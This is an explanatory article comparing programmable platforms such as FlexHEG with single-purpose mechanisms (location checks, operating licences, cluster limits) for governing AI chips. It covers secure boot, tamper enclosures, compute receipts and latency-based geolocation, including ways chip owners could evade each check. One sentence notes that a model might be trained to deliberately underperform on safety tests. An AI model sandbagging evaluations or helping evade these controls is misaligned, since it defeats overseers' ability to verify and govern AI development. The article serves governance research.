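# Programmable platforms and purpose-bound mechanisms for governing AI chips

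## What the two kinds of chip governance mechanism are

Hardware-enabled governance mechanisms are features of AI chips, or of the equipment around them, that report on or restrict how people use the chips. Researchers have proposed them mainly to help governments enforce export controls and to let rival states check that each is keeping to an agreement about AI. The proposals fall into two kinds. A programmable platform is a secure hardware base on which authorised parties can install rules about the use of an AI chip and later change them. A purpose-bound mechanism does one governance job, such as confirming roughly where a chip is, and has no supported way of being given another.

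### Why the rules would go into chips

An AI accelerator is a processor built to do many simple arithmetic operations at once, which is most of the work in training or running a neural network. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for drawing images. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) argue for making accelerators the point of control because developers need huge quantities of them to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) and because their supply chain is extremely concentrated. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), adds that a small number of allied countries covers the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so a few governments acting together could ensure that every new one carried a given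 mechanism. Data and algorithms offer no comparable bottleneck, because anyone who has them can copy them.

The United States has used this bottleneck since October 2022 by restricting exports of AI chips to China. Such restrictions are much harder to enforce once a chip has left the country, whereas a rule built into the chip would stay with it. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. CNAS wrote in December 2024 that neither exporters nor the US Department of Commerce had a reliable way of knowing who held a chip after export, so the controls applied to harmless and suspect buyers alike.

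### The hardware-security ideas involved

The difficulty is that the chip sits in a building that belongs to the inspected party, meaning the owner or state whose activity the mechanism reports on or restricts. A blog post by struct (2024) compared such mechanisms to digital rights management, the technology that stops people from copying films they have bought. The comparison is fair because in both cases the device has to keep working as intended even though its owner, who has physical access to it and plenty of time, may want it to do something else.

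Most of a chip's rules would be in its firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware. Anyone who can replace the firmware can usually change how the device behaves. As the security blogger mjg59 (2023) points out in *Roots of Trust are difficult*, an inspector can't establish that firmware is genuine by querying it, because malicious firmware can return a false answer. The standard remedy is secure boot, in which code in the processor checks the firmware's digital signature before the firmware runs. The signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the signature is wrong, the firmware does not run. Intel's version is called Boot Guard, and AMD's is called Platform Secure Boot.

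The first component in that chain, which nothing else checks, is the root of trust. With secure boot it is the processor itself. mjg59 finds this reasonable, because nobody can compute anything without trusting the processor. It is harder to accept for a government that has to trust a processor from a rival's chip industry, which is one reason Petrie and colleagues prefer a separate, open-source security chip to one hidden inside a closed accelerator design. Open designs of roughly this sort already exist for data-centre chips. One is Caliptra, a root of trust that chipmakers can build into their own products to check the integrity of changeable code and to authorise firmware updates. NCC Group (2023), a security firm, audited it for Microsoft.

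Attestation lets someone make these checks remotely. The device holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement about its identity or what it is running, and the remote party checks the signature. According to CNAS, Google already uses on-chip mechanisms to verify remotely that chips in its data centres are uncompromised. But an attestation proves only that someone used the key, so an owner who extracts the key from the chip can sign any statement.

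Two kinds of casing address physical tampering. A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responsive enclosure detects the attempt and erases the keys or disables the chip. Petrie and colleagues think the tamper-evident kind could be quicker and simpler to make, since it probably needs neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism, but it only helps where inspectors can visit the chips and misuse doesn't have to be stopped immediately. Existing products are weakest against physical attack. CNAS notes that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, put "sophisticated physical attacks" outside the scope of the security features on its Hopper GPUs.

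### Three questions that "flexible" and "narrow" run together

People may call a mechanism flexible or narrow based on how many functions the hardware can perform, who can change those functions, or whether the device only verifies (proves to others what a chip did) or also enforces (stops the chip from doing something). These are separate design choices, so a proposal can be flexible in one respect and narrow in another.

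Common classifications of chip governance mechanisms focus mainly on the difference between verifying and enforcing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, groups 20 mechanisms under monitoring, verification and enforcement. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, classes both cluster-size limits and expiring licences as "rule enforcement". These groupings are useful for a regulator who knows what they want done, but they do not separate platforms from purpose-bound mechanisms, because a platform can fall under every heading.

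Four examples help to keep the questions apart.

- **A location check** times a signal between a chip and a server at a known place, which puts an upper bound on the distance between them.
- **An operating licence** is a signed, expiring permission without which a chip stops or restricts its work.
- **A cluster-size limit** restricts how many chips can exchange data at high speed, so that a buyer can use them for ordinary work but not for training a frontier model.
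- **FlexHEG**, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is the most fully described programmable platform. It puts an auxiliary computer, the guarantee processor, next to the AI chip in a secure enclosure, where it can watch the chip's data traffic and check rules.

The location check, the licence and the cluster limit each have one function, while FlexHEG's list of functions is open-ended. A mechanism with one function can still have adjustable settings. CNAS wants the exporter to be able to update the technical parameters of a cluster limit, so that the policy can follow changes in how developers train models instead of fixing one approach for a whole generation of hardware. Being able to change the permitted number of chips makes the limit more adaptable, and it needs no general-purpose processor. But the exporter cannot turn the cluster limit into, say, a test of what data went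 into a model.

The same function can also be built in at different depths in the chip. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design*, describes a minimal operating licence that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update, possibly within a year for chips that already have certain fairly common security features. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building the licence check into the silicon, with thousands of small security blocks spread over the chip, each of which independently checks for an up-to-date authorisation. This is meant to be more secure, because a well-equipped attacker might defeat a firmware licence by attacking a single point of failure. The two designs also differ in how firmly they are bound to their purpose, since circuitry that only checks licences cannot be given another function, while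 anyone who can sign new firmware for a chip could in principle add a second purpose to a firmware licence.

The update authority is the party or group whose signatures a device requires before it accepts new rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) allows for anything from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states, that is, a fixed minimum number out of an agreed group. If the owner is the update authority, FlexHEG helps him make believable statements to customers or regulators, but it binds him only until he changes the rules. The same hardware can bind him against his will if a quorum of states holds the keys.

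Purpose-bound mechanisms can also be under shared control. CNAS suggests that issuing an operating licence could require the agreement of several parties, including governments and companies, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* raises the same possibility. An argument for multilateral control is therefore not in itself an argument for programmability, although the two are often made together.

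The location check shows the difference between verifying and enforcing most clearly. If the server sends the signal and times the reply, the chip only has to sign its answer, and an official can decide how to act on the result. If the chip does the timing and slows itself down when it cannot prove that it is outside a forbidden region, the check is a form of enforcement. CNAS warns that this second design needs much stronger security on the chip, because it gives the owner a reason to tamper with the measurement. Licences and cluster limits are inherently enforcement mechanisms. FlexHEG is a verification mechanism, and Petrie and colleagues make enforcement an option that the firmware can add.

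| Example | Functions the hardware can perform | Who can change them | Verifies or enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | One | The chipmaker, where the check runs in firmware | Verifies; enforces if the chip slows itself down |
| Operating licence | One | The chipmaker if it is in firmware, nobody if it is in circuitry; the issuer decides only who gets a licence | Enforces |
| Cluster-size limit | One, with adjustable settings | The exporter can change the settings, not the function | Enforces |
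| FlexHEG | Open-ended | The update authority: anyone from the owner to a quorum of states | Verifies; enforcement optional |

The rows of this table can overlap. Petrie and colleagues list location checks, expiring licences and cluster limits among the uses for FlexHEG, where each would be a policy module, a piece of updatable code that makes the platform check or enforce a particular rule. They had already proposed in 2024 that every device might keep a permanent right to fall back to a minimal set of rules, perhaps only a cluster-size limit. A platform and a purpose-bound mechanism can therefore do the same governance job. They differ in what else the hardware could be made to do, which makes platforms both attractive and worrying.

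### Where the disagreement began

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Department of Commerce that runs export controls, tightened its rules on AI chips. It also asked for hardware-based ways to limit the training of large models with dangerous capabilities, and said that chips with such features might be exempt from the restrictions. Two reports followed in January 2024, one from CNAS and one from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The RAND report, by Kulp and colleagues, had the two relevant export classifications in its title. CNAS later drew on the RAND report for both offline licensing, a form of operating licence, and the "fixed set", a form of cluster limit. Both mechanisms were designed for this specific regulatory problem.

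The CNAS report only partly fits the same description. Much of its argument concerns verification and operating licences, but it also sketches a "flexible platform" for implementing different governance mechanisms as needed. The platform's central component is a hardened security module that blocks the chip unless the firmware is valid and up to date and, where the rules require one, the licence is current. The platform can be adapted by updating the chip's ordinary firmware and software. The module guards these updates and does not have to examine what the chip is computing.

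The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* cites both January reports and goes further, setting two requirements that together, it claims, distinguish its proposal from others. First, nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently ruining the device. Second, decision-makers should have as much flexibility as possible "without retooling the hardware", so the processor that judges compliance must be capable of general-purpose computation and must receive many kinds of information about the code and its context. The mechanism should support rules ranging from a cap on the total arithmetic in a training run to compulsory safety tests during training.

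The two requirements have different justifications. The memo calls for a check that nobody can bypass because punishment after the fact may be pointless if the violation has already caused a catastrophe. That is a reason for strong enforcement, which a fixed off-switch in silicon could provide as well as a platform could. Petrie and colleagues justify general-purpose computation in their interim report from the same month. They argue that it is hard to predict which rules and kinds of verification people will eventually need, and that a device that can take new rules avoids accumulating outdated or overly blunt ones. They mean "general-purpose" broadly, allowing in a footnote that in an ambitious version the logic on the device might itself be a large AI model.

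Some of the same people have worked on both approaches. Aarne was an author of the CNAS report before he was an author of the FlexHEG reports, and Petrie designed the minimal firmware licence a few months before he led the work on FlexHEG. The FlexHEG design has also changed. The August 2024 version permanently disabled the accelerator when it detected tampering. In the 2025 report, Petrie and colleagues widen the definition of FlexHEG, make permanent disabling optional (the device would still erase its keys), and concede that early versions may have to compromise on security and on the sophistication of the rules.

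In December 2024, CNAS leaned towards building a narrow mechanism first. It advised US policymakers to identify mechanisms that are ready for immediate use, such as country-level location verification, and to fund research into trustworthy ones for higher-stakes applications. This advice is about timing and leaves open the choice between a platform and a set of purpose-bound mechanisms. The paper does not argue strongly for any particular technical implementation. Hodgkins, Petrie and colleagues (2025) want mechanisms of this sort for both reporting on training and enforcing policy. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which drew on an interdisciplinary workshop, they also found open questions about how to implement them.

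## How a programmable platform works

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the fullest engineering account of a programmable platform. This design study leaves several options open for most parts, so FlexHEG, the platform it describes, is more a family of designs than a single device. The full version has two main parts, the guarantee processor and the secure enclosure. Training a frontier model takes thousands of accelerators, so the guarantee processors also need encrypted links to combine their records.

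### The guarantee processor

The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer. It receives measurements of the accelerator, the time from a reliable clock, and policy modules signed by the update authority. It outputs signed claims about what the accelerator did and, if a rule requires enforcement, a decision to allow or block an operation.

The processor could take its measurements from several sources. It could read the accelerator's memory, which holds the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It could log the traffic between accelerators, or the kernels, which are the small programs that an accelerator runs. It could also measure electrical power or read performance counters, which tally operations inside the chip. None of these is fully reliable alone. A log of kernels helps only if the accelerator runs the kernels it receives. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100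 accelerator already has counters for arithmetic operations, but that they were meant for debugging and firmware can access them, which makes them weak evidence against a hostile owner. Power readings are hard to falsify without physical changes, but they give only a rough idea of what the chip is computing. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining several sources, because a cheating owner would then have to keep all the false readings consistent.

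A stronger check is to redo some of the arithmetic. Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor about as powerful as one of the 192 processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, which would let it recompute roughly half a per cent of the chip's work. Checking this small share can still expose false results, provided the owner cannot predict which results the processor will check. If one result in a hundred is false, the chance that 500 random checks all miss is 0.99^500, or less than 1 per cent.

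Because the guarantee processor is separate, its designers can publish its design without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets, and it is small enough for auditors to check thoroughly. Someone could still add a backdoor during manufacturing, so Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing randomly chosen chips with the published design, or fitting three guarantee processors from different makers and using the majority result. A sound processor can still apply a bad test. The policy module might block a permitted job, or a developer might find a forbidden job that it lets through.

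### Access to the data path

A guarantee processor in a spare slot beside the accelerator would be easy to add, but the owner might be able to feed it false readings. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne favour an interlock, a component on the only route by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. The guarantee processor can read whatever arrives there, block it if necessary, and encrypt whatever leaves. The accelerator can remain a black box, so its designer has less to disclose and engineers can adapt the interlock more quickly to a new type of chip.

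An interlock that cannot keep up with the chip's traffic slows down the whole accelerator. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring accelerators over a connection called NVLink, and 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe, the connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting the memory traffic would take about 11 per cent of the chip's computing power, compared with 3 per cent for NVLink and 0.5 per cent for PCIe. They guess that a burden becomes significant once it adds 1 or 2 per cent to costs, or 5 per cent where regulation requires the device. If costs rise roughly in proportion to the computing power used, an interlock between the chip and its memory looks too expensive without dedicated encryption circuits, while one between the chip and the network looks affordable. Ansari says it is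 an open question how much passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor would reduce performance. Petrie and Aarne's estimates don't answer it, because they cover encryption but not delay.

The network interface card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre, is the cheapest place to put an interlock and the easiest for outside developers to access. Operators can already replace it with another company's product. Amazon fits its own cards and uses them as a security boundary in its Nitro system. Modern cards contain programmable processors and encryption hardware, and can handle 800 gigabits a second. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider a modified network card the most promising interlock for developers who do not make accelerators themselves.

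Such a card would miss much of the data that passes between chips, however. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 72 accelerators exchange data over NVLink, and the network cards carry only the traffic to the rest of the data centre. To monitor what those 72 chips exchange, the card would have to read their memory, and a skilled owner might falsify the readings in one of the several components they travel through. In April 2025 Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which protects a customer's work from the operator of the machine, also blocked third-party devices from reading the memory directly. The large cloud companies have their own network hardware and protocols. They could probably replace these with a FlexHEG version, but at some cost.

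### The secure enclosure

An enclosure has to let in power, data and coolant, and let out data and heat, while keeping tools and probes away from the electronics. A tamper-responsive version might have a fine conductive mesh in its walls and monitor its electrical resistance, which changes if someone drills through the mesh. Other sensors could detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and sudden changes of temperature. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), who devised the original concept, also calls for ultrasonic and electromagnetic noise around the casing to stop anyone from picking up secrets from signals that leak through it.

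The device could also be designed to destroy the accelerator when the sensors detect an intrusion. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that would discharge a damaging voltage into the chip. Engineers could add these to existing hardware. Another option is to scatter thousands or millions of one-time electrical switches through the chip and trip them all at once, but the chip's designer would have to build these in from the start. The most experimental option is to ignite a reactive material, nanothermite, on the chip's surface.

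Another kind of enclosure needs no battery. It uses a physically unclonable function, which derives a secret key from measurements of an object's unique physical characteristics, in this case perhaps the electrical properties of the enclosure wall. Damage to the wall changes the measurements, so the device can no longer produce the key. Detecting damage this way may take seconds, which is too slow for some attacks, so the design might still need active sensors.

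Cooling and repairs make an accelerator harder to protect physically than a small security chip. A Blackwell accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and every opening for air or liquid is a possible way in for an attacker. Accelerators also fail often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design than one around each chip, but more of its contents will need repair, and an attacker who gets through it reaches many accelerators at once. One way to avoid repairs is to include spare accelerators and never open the enclosure.

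Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them by April 2025. Petrie and Aarne nevertheless think a nation state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they say the cost per device is difficult to estimate. That cost matters because an attacker might need to break only one device to steal a model's weights, but thousands to escape a limit on training.

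### Encrypted links between devices

An accelerator that works on one piece of a large training run may appear to be doing nothing more than ordinary matrix multiplication. The guarantee processors can only say something about the whole run if they can establish which devices took part. Petrie and Aarne propose a procedure that sets this up before the work starts:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others, giving an ID for each.
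2. Each guarantee processor obtains the public keys of the devices it will send to, either from a local table or from an external authority that can also approve or refuse the connection.
3. It generates a random session key for its outgoing data, encrypts that key with the recipients' public keys and sends it to them.
4. The recipients decrypt the session key and use it to read the sender's data.

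The result is data that only the declared devices can read, along with a reliable record of the cluster's layout. That record is already enough to enforce a cluster-size limit. If the external authority handles the keys, it receives a report of every cluster before the work begins, so some owners will prefer the local table.

Each sender uses one key for all its recipients, which is the scheme's weak point. Sharing a key suits AI work, where one device often sends the same data to many others, but anyone who breaks into a single recipient can read and imitate messages from every device that sends to it. Senders could limit the imitation by occasionally using their private keys to sign a summary of what they have sent. A less demanding version would authenticate only a random sample of the traffic, but it would give up confidentiality, and an owner who altered a few messages might escape notice.

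### From signed receipts to a private claim

The design's privacy depends on receipts, Petrie and colleagues' term for signed records of what data a device processed and how. Guarantee processors can combine detailed receipts into a more general one and release only the general one.

Suppose that three devices, A, B and C, contribute to one model, and that a regulator wants to know whether its training took fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of computer arithmetic). This is the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. A performs 4 × 10^24 operations and sends its results to B, together with a log that reads "A: 4 × 10^24". B performs 3 × 10^24, adds its own line and passes its results and the longer log to C. C performs 2 × 10^24 and adds a third line. The policy module on C then computes

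4 × 10^24 + 3 × 10^24 + 2 × 10^24 = 9 × 10^24,

compares the sum with 10^25, and signs the statement that the model took fewer than 10^25 operations. The log stays on the devices. The regulator checks the signature and C's attestation that it was running the agreed module, and learns neither the three counts nor the total. As far as the regulator can tell, the model might have taken a tenth as much.

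This arrangement takes little computation because the regulator trusts the hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographically prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, can offer a similar assurance without a trusted counter. But Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that generating these proofs for AI workloads still takes a lot of computation. A receipt needs only a signature, but it is worthless if someone has extracted the signing key or tampered with the count.

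The log needs a separate line for each device because accelerators in a training run constantly send results back and forth. Suppose each device kept only a running total. A does 4 × 10^24 operations and sends its results to B, which does another 3 × 10^24 and returns its results with a total of 7 × 10^24. If A then adds its own 4 × 10^24 again, the total rises to 11 × 10^24, and an honest developer would appear to have crossed the threshold. With separate lines, A recognizes its own entry in the returned log and does not add it again. If two logs contain different counts for the same device, the higher one is more recent, because a count can only go up. Each device therefore keeps the highest count it has received for every other device, and the total is the sum of all the lines. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a log for a million devices would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small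 compared with the gigabytes that accelerators routinely exchange.

Undercounting is harder to prevent. A developer could do half the training on other machines and then feed the half-trained model to A as if it were ordinary data. The design switches each accelerator off and on before the count starts, which clears anything left in its memory from an earlier job. It also records a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of any data that comes from outside. The developer then has to show either that an auditor has inspected data with the same fingerprint or that the data has existed for some minimum time. A three-month minimum would not stop a developer from chaining together ten runs of 10^26 operations, but it would stretch the project over more than two years. The devices could accept small amounts of unexplained data as long as they track the running total.

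An accurate count for one model does not show that the developer has no second, larger model. To check for that, Petrie and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which the owner presents receipts for everything that all their chips have done and shows that this work, plus idle time, adds up to the chips' full capacity. The verifier then needs a complete list of the chips, which the devices cannot supply.

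Counting operations is among the simplest things a policy module could do. To show that a developer did not use a particular training method, the devices would need a compute graph, a record of which operations acted on which data. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators might add a gigabyte to this record every second, so no single device could keep a copy for long and the devices would have to analyse it in pieces. Dalrymple mentions the alternative of checking a plan of the whole computation in advance and having each device confirm that it is carrying out its part. This does not work for models in which the data's route depends on the data itself, as in many current designs.

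Petrie and Aarne also consider less demanding methods. Human auditors could read the logs, but this would expose the developer's secrets to them. A classifier could look for suspicious patterns of use without the developer's help, but an owner who can test it repeatedly may find a way to disguise forbidden use. Developers could also be limited to a programming framework that lacks the forbidden functions, but they would have to change how they work.

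### Verifying, enforcing, committing and licensing on the same hardware

If the hardware includes an interlock that can block data, most of the difference between verification and enforcement is in the software. To verify, the policy module computes a result and signs a claim. The owner decides whether to show the claim to anyone, and the accelerator keeps running either way.

To enforce a rule, the guarantee processor runs the same comparison before the operation instead of afterwards. With a limit of 10^25, it would allow the three devices to reach 9 × 10^24 but block the step that would take them over the limit. For enforcement, the software also needs a way to make the owner install new rules, such as an expiry date on the old ones. Verification doesn't need this, because each claim can be labelled with the version of the rules it refers to.

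A binding commitment is a rule that the owner chooses and then cannot withdraw for a fixed period. The extra software has to reject any attempt to remove the rule before its end date and sign a statement that the commitment is in force. It also needs a clock that the owner cannot change. Two rival states could each commit to limit their training on condition that the other does the same, and renew their commitments well before they expire, so that a refusal to renew would serve as a warning. Petrie and colleagues admit that it is difficult to make two such commitments take effect at the same time, and suggest that the states take turns, each committing a portion of its chips at a time.

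For a general operating licence, the module only has to check the issuer's signature and the expiry date, not the workload. A licence that applies only to large training runs would also use the compute count. Petrie and colleagues think an expiring permission is the only reliable remote off-switch, because an owner who controls what reaches the device could block a stop signal. The licence can arrive by any channel, including one that carries data only inwards, so the device never has to send anything out.

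Dalrymple defines FlexHEG more strictly than Petrie and colleagues did in 2025. He requires that the governing authority be able to prevent forbidden computations whatever the owner does, and that the owner be able to trust that no future update will let anyone secretly read or alter their data. A device that only signs claims would meet the 2025 definition but not Dalrymple's.

### Integrated, retrofitted, firmware and software versions

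How much of this an owner could evade depends on where the guarantee processor's work is done. Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of adding the processor, and the more secure ones tend to take longer to deploy.

| Version | Where the check runs | Security | Time to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | In new circuits on the accelerator chip or its board | Best, because signals inside a chip are hard to alter | Slowest: several years of design, then a wait while new chips displace old ones |
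| Retrofitted | In an added device or a replaced part, such as the network card | Easier to detach from the accelerator, so more depends on the enclosure | Sooner, and possible for existing accelerators |
| Firmware | On processors that the accelerator already contains | Limited by existing protections and hard for outsiders to audit | Fast, if the manufacturer signs the update |
| Software | On the CPU that manages the accelerators | Weakest against an owner with physical access | Fastest |

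The firmware version is plausible because accelerators already contain suitable processors. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small control cores on each GPU, and some of them serve as a system processor with access to everything on the chip. The main difficulty is that outsiders would have to trust a proprietary design. On a chip without the right protections, an attacker might also get past secure boot by disturbing the voltage as the chip checks the firmware's signature.

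Software versions rely on a trusted execution environment, a protected mode of a processor that provides signed evidence of what code it is running. In April 2025 the companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security were developing ways to use these environments to record how a developer trained a model. Such a record can help with verification, but it cannot enforce anything, because the developer can still run other software that keeps no record.

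Petrie and Aarne point out that a regulator could get round this by combining the two faster versions. The firmware would require a licence, which the regulator would renew only after receiving satisfactory evidence from the software. That would give some control over future use without new hardware, but it would be no more secure than the existing chips. This may be acceptable for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a large effort to break the chips' security. It is much less acceptable between rival states.

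### What the platform cannot observe

A guarantee processor can distinguish permitted from forbidden work only if the computations differ. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that looks for vulnerabilities in a computer system. The computation is the same whether the user means to repair or exploit them. The device also cannot establish who ultimately benefits from a job, or test whether a model is "safe" until someone has defined safety precisely enough for a program to check. It could prove that a developer ran a particular safety test, but not that the test was a good one. Proving that the developer had not trained the model to deliberately do badly on the test would require much further work.

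The system also cannot track what happens on chips outside it. A developer who moves a model's weights to ordinary chips can train them further or merge them with other weights, and no receipt will record it. Petrie and colleagues think this is unlikely to help the developer more than a tenfold increase in computing power would, and they suggest setting thresholds cautiously to allow for it. A stricter rule could keep the weights encrypted so that only approved FlexHEG devices can use them. This would prevent much of the problem, but a usable model has to produce output, and the device cannot track how that output is used elsewhere.

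Outputs that look harmless can still help a developer get around a limit. The developer could train several networks separately, each below the threshold and good at one kind of question, and then send each question to the right network. Because the networks barely communicate, the devices could not easily detect that the networks form one larger system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to be less capable than a single network of the same total size, and suggest that regulators require basic reports on training runs and look for suspiciously similar ones. The platform also provides no information about chips that lack it, so inspectors and intelligence agencies would still have to find those.

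### What exists so far

Several ingredients of a programmable platform already exist in ordinary products. *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites iPhones, whose hardware is meant to block apps from outside Apple's store, and Nvidia GPUs that restrict cryptocurrency mining. Running a customer's own code inside protected hardware is an older idea, which the security blog Unmitigated Risk traces to nCipher's nShield modules and to the IBM 4758, which went on sale in 1998 with a casing that responded to tampering. Those devices closely resemble the guarantee processor and its enclosure, but they were built to protect small amounts of secret data and did not have to supervise an accelerator.

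Petrie and colleagues name two open-source roots of trust, Caliptra and OpenTitan, as possible starting points for a guarantee processor. Someone would still have to connect either one to the accelerator's data and add the compute counting and the rest of the policy software.

FlexHEG prototypes have been more modest than the full design. In August 2024 Petrie and colleagues reported work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, with the AI processor making up most of the cost. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne mentioned a prototype that takes detailed power measurements from outside the accelerator. It tests one source of evidence but does not demonstrate the interlock or the counting of operations across many devices.

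Funding for further work arrived in late 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) invited research that would demonstrate feasibility and advance the technology's maturity. The fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists about $4.1 million in recommended grants, including $1.23 million for the engineering company Amodo Design, $1.34 million for two projects at Earendil, $461,000 for TamperSec, and about $1 million for university groups. Longterm Wiki, an online database, also records a 2024 grant of $500,000 to Saturn Data "to support work on prototyping" FlexHEG devices. These sums are useful for research, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working version for leading accelerators would cost between $10 million and $100 million.

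In April 2026 Ansari still rated on-chip compute metering, including the FlexHEG version, as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. He relied on published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, so his ratings could lag behind what the grant recipients have built. However, Petrie and Aarne also described substantial remaining work a year earlier. Their roadmap allows 2 to 10 person-years for adapting existing tamper-evident methods to data centres, 10 to 40 for designing an open guarantee processor, and roughly another 24 for recording and checking the compute graph. They think a breakthrough would matter most in this last part.

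## How purpose-bound mechanisms work

A location check, an embedded off-switch and a limit on connections between chips can work without examining what the accelerator is computing, which makes them much simpler than FlexHEG. Hodgkins and colleagues treat location checks, licences and cluster limits as separate functions, each with its own technical problems and ways to cheat. It is harder to tell what would stop someone from using one of these mechanisms for a second purpose, because that depends on how engineers build it as well as on what it does.

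### Timing a chip's reply

GPS can give a position to within a few metres, but its signals rarely get through the walls of a data centre, and researchers have built a device that fakes them for about $200. Measuring delay is cruder and harder to cheat, because nobody can send a signal faster than light. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, explains the method. It relies on landmarks, which are ordinary servers at known places. A basic check has four steps:

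1. A landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is a fresh random number, and records the time.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and returns the signature.
3. The landmark records when the reply arrives and checks the signature with the matching public key.
4. The landmark converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The chip takes the random number as input and outputs the signature. The landmark also needs its own position and an accurate clock. The number must be unpredictable, or the chip's owner could collect signatures in advance and store them on a computer next to the landmark.

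Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply comes back after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km:

10 ms × 200 km/ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

Any time the chip spends signing means it is closer still. IAPS illustrates the calculation with a landmark in Osaka and real delays between data centres. The last column below repeats the calculation with the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, in case an owner finds a radio or laser link faster than fibre.

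| Where the chip is | One-way delay to Osaka | Greatest distance at fibre speed | Greatest distance at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

If signals travel at fibre speed, the Tokyo chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, so it can't be in China. The Shanghai chip's circle does include China, so an official can't rule China out. This doesn't prove the chip is there, since a chip in Tokyo with a very bad connection could give the same result. Using the speed of light in a vacuum is safer against cheating, but it widens the Tokyo chip's circle enough to reach China too. After experimenting with real delays, IAPS thinks this stricter limit might fail to clear honest chips more than half the time.

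An owner can easily slow a reply down, but this only makes the chip look farther away. If the Shanghai chip answers after 60 milliseconds instead of 48, its circle grows from about 4,800 km to 6,000 km. An official who clears only chips that answer within a set time will still not clear it.

Added delay helps a dishonest owner more when the official asks whether the chip could be where the owner claims. IAPS gives the example of a chip that should be in Gdansk, Poland, but is in Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave about 100 km away. A slightly slower reply would be consistent with both cities. If officials estimate the chip's position from its distances to several landmarks, the owner can also mislead them by delaying replies to only some landmarks. IAPS cites 2010 work by Gill and colleagues in which added delay moved a computer's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance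 of escaping detection.

Officials may still want such estimates, because internet traffic takes detours that make the simple limit very loose. A round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. An unsigned plan, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven professors. It would have the landmarks measure delays among themselves to learn how delay relates to distance in each region. Each landmark would then typically send the chip 20 signals and use the fastest reply, since congestion can only slow a signal down. The plan cites research that was accurate to about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks.

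The distance from such a calibration is a statistical estimate, so an unusually fast connection can make a chip look closer than it is. An owner could get one by leasing dark fibre, a private optical line that avoids the usual congestion and detours. IAPS very roughly estimates that a line between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. The simple limit of 200 km per millisecond still holds, because light travels no faster in dark fibre than in other fibre.

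These measurements locate the key, so officials have to assume that it is still in the chip. An owner who extracts the key can send the chip to Shanghai and leave a cheap computer in Osaka to sign every challenge within a few milliseconds. Without the key, the computer in Osaka would have to forward each challenge to Shanghai and wait for the signature, and the landmark would detect the delay. The plan therefore allows the server's main processor to pass messages to and from the accelerator but not to sign them.

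Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest recognising each GPU by measurable differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests. This is encouraging, but a working system would have to tell a very large number of chips apart, even when some owners were trying to imitate another chip's fingerprint.

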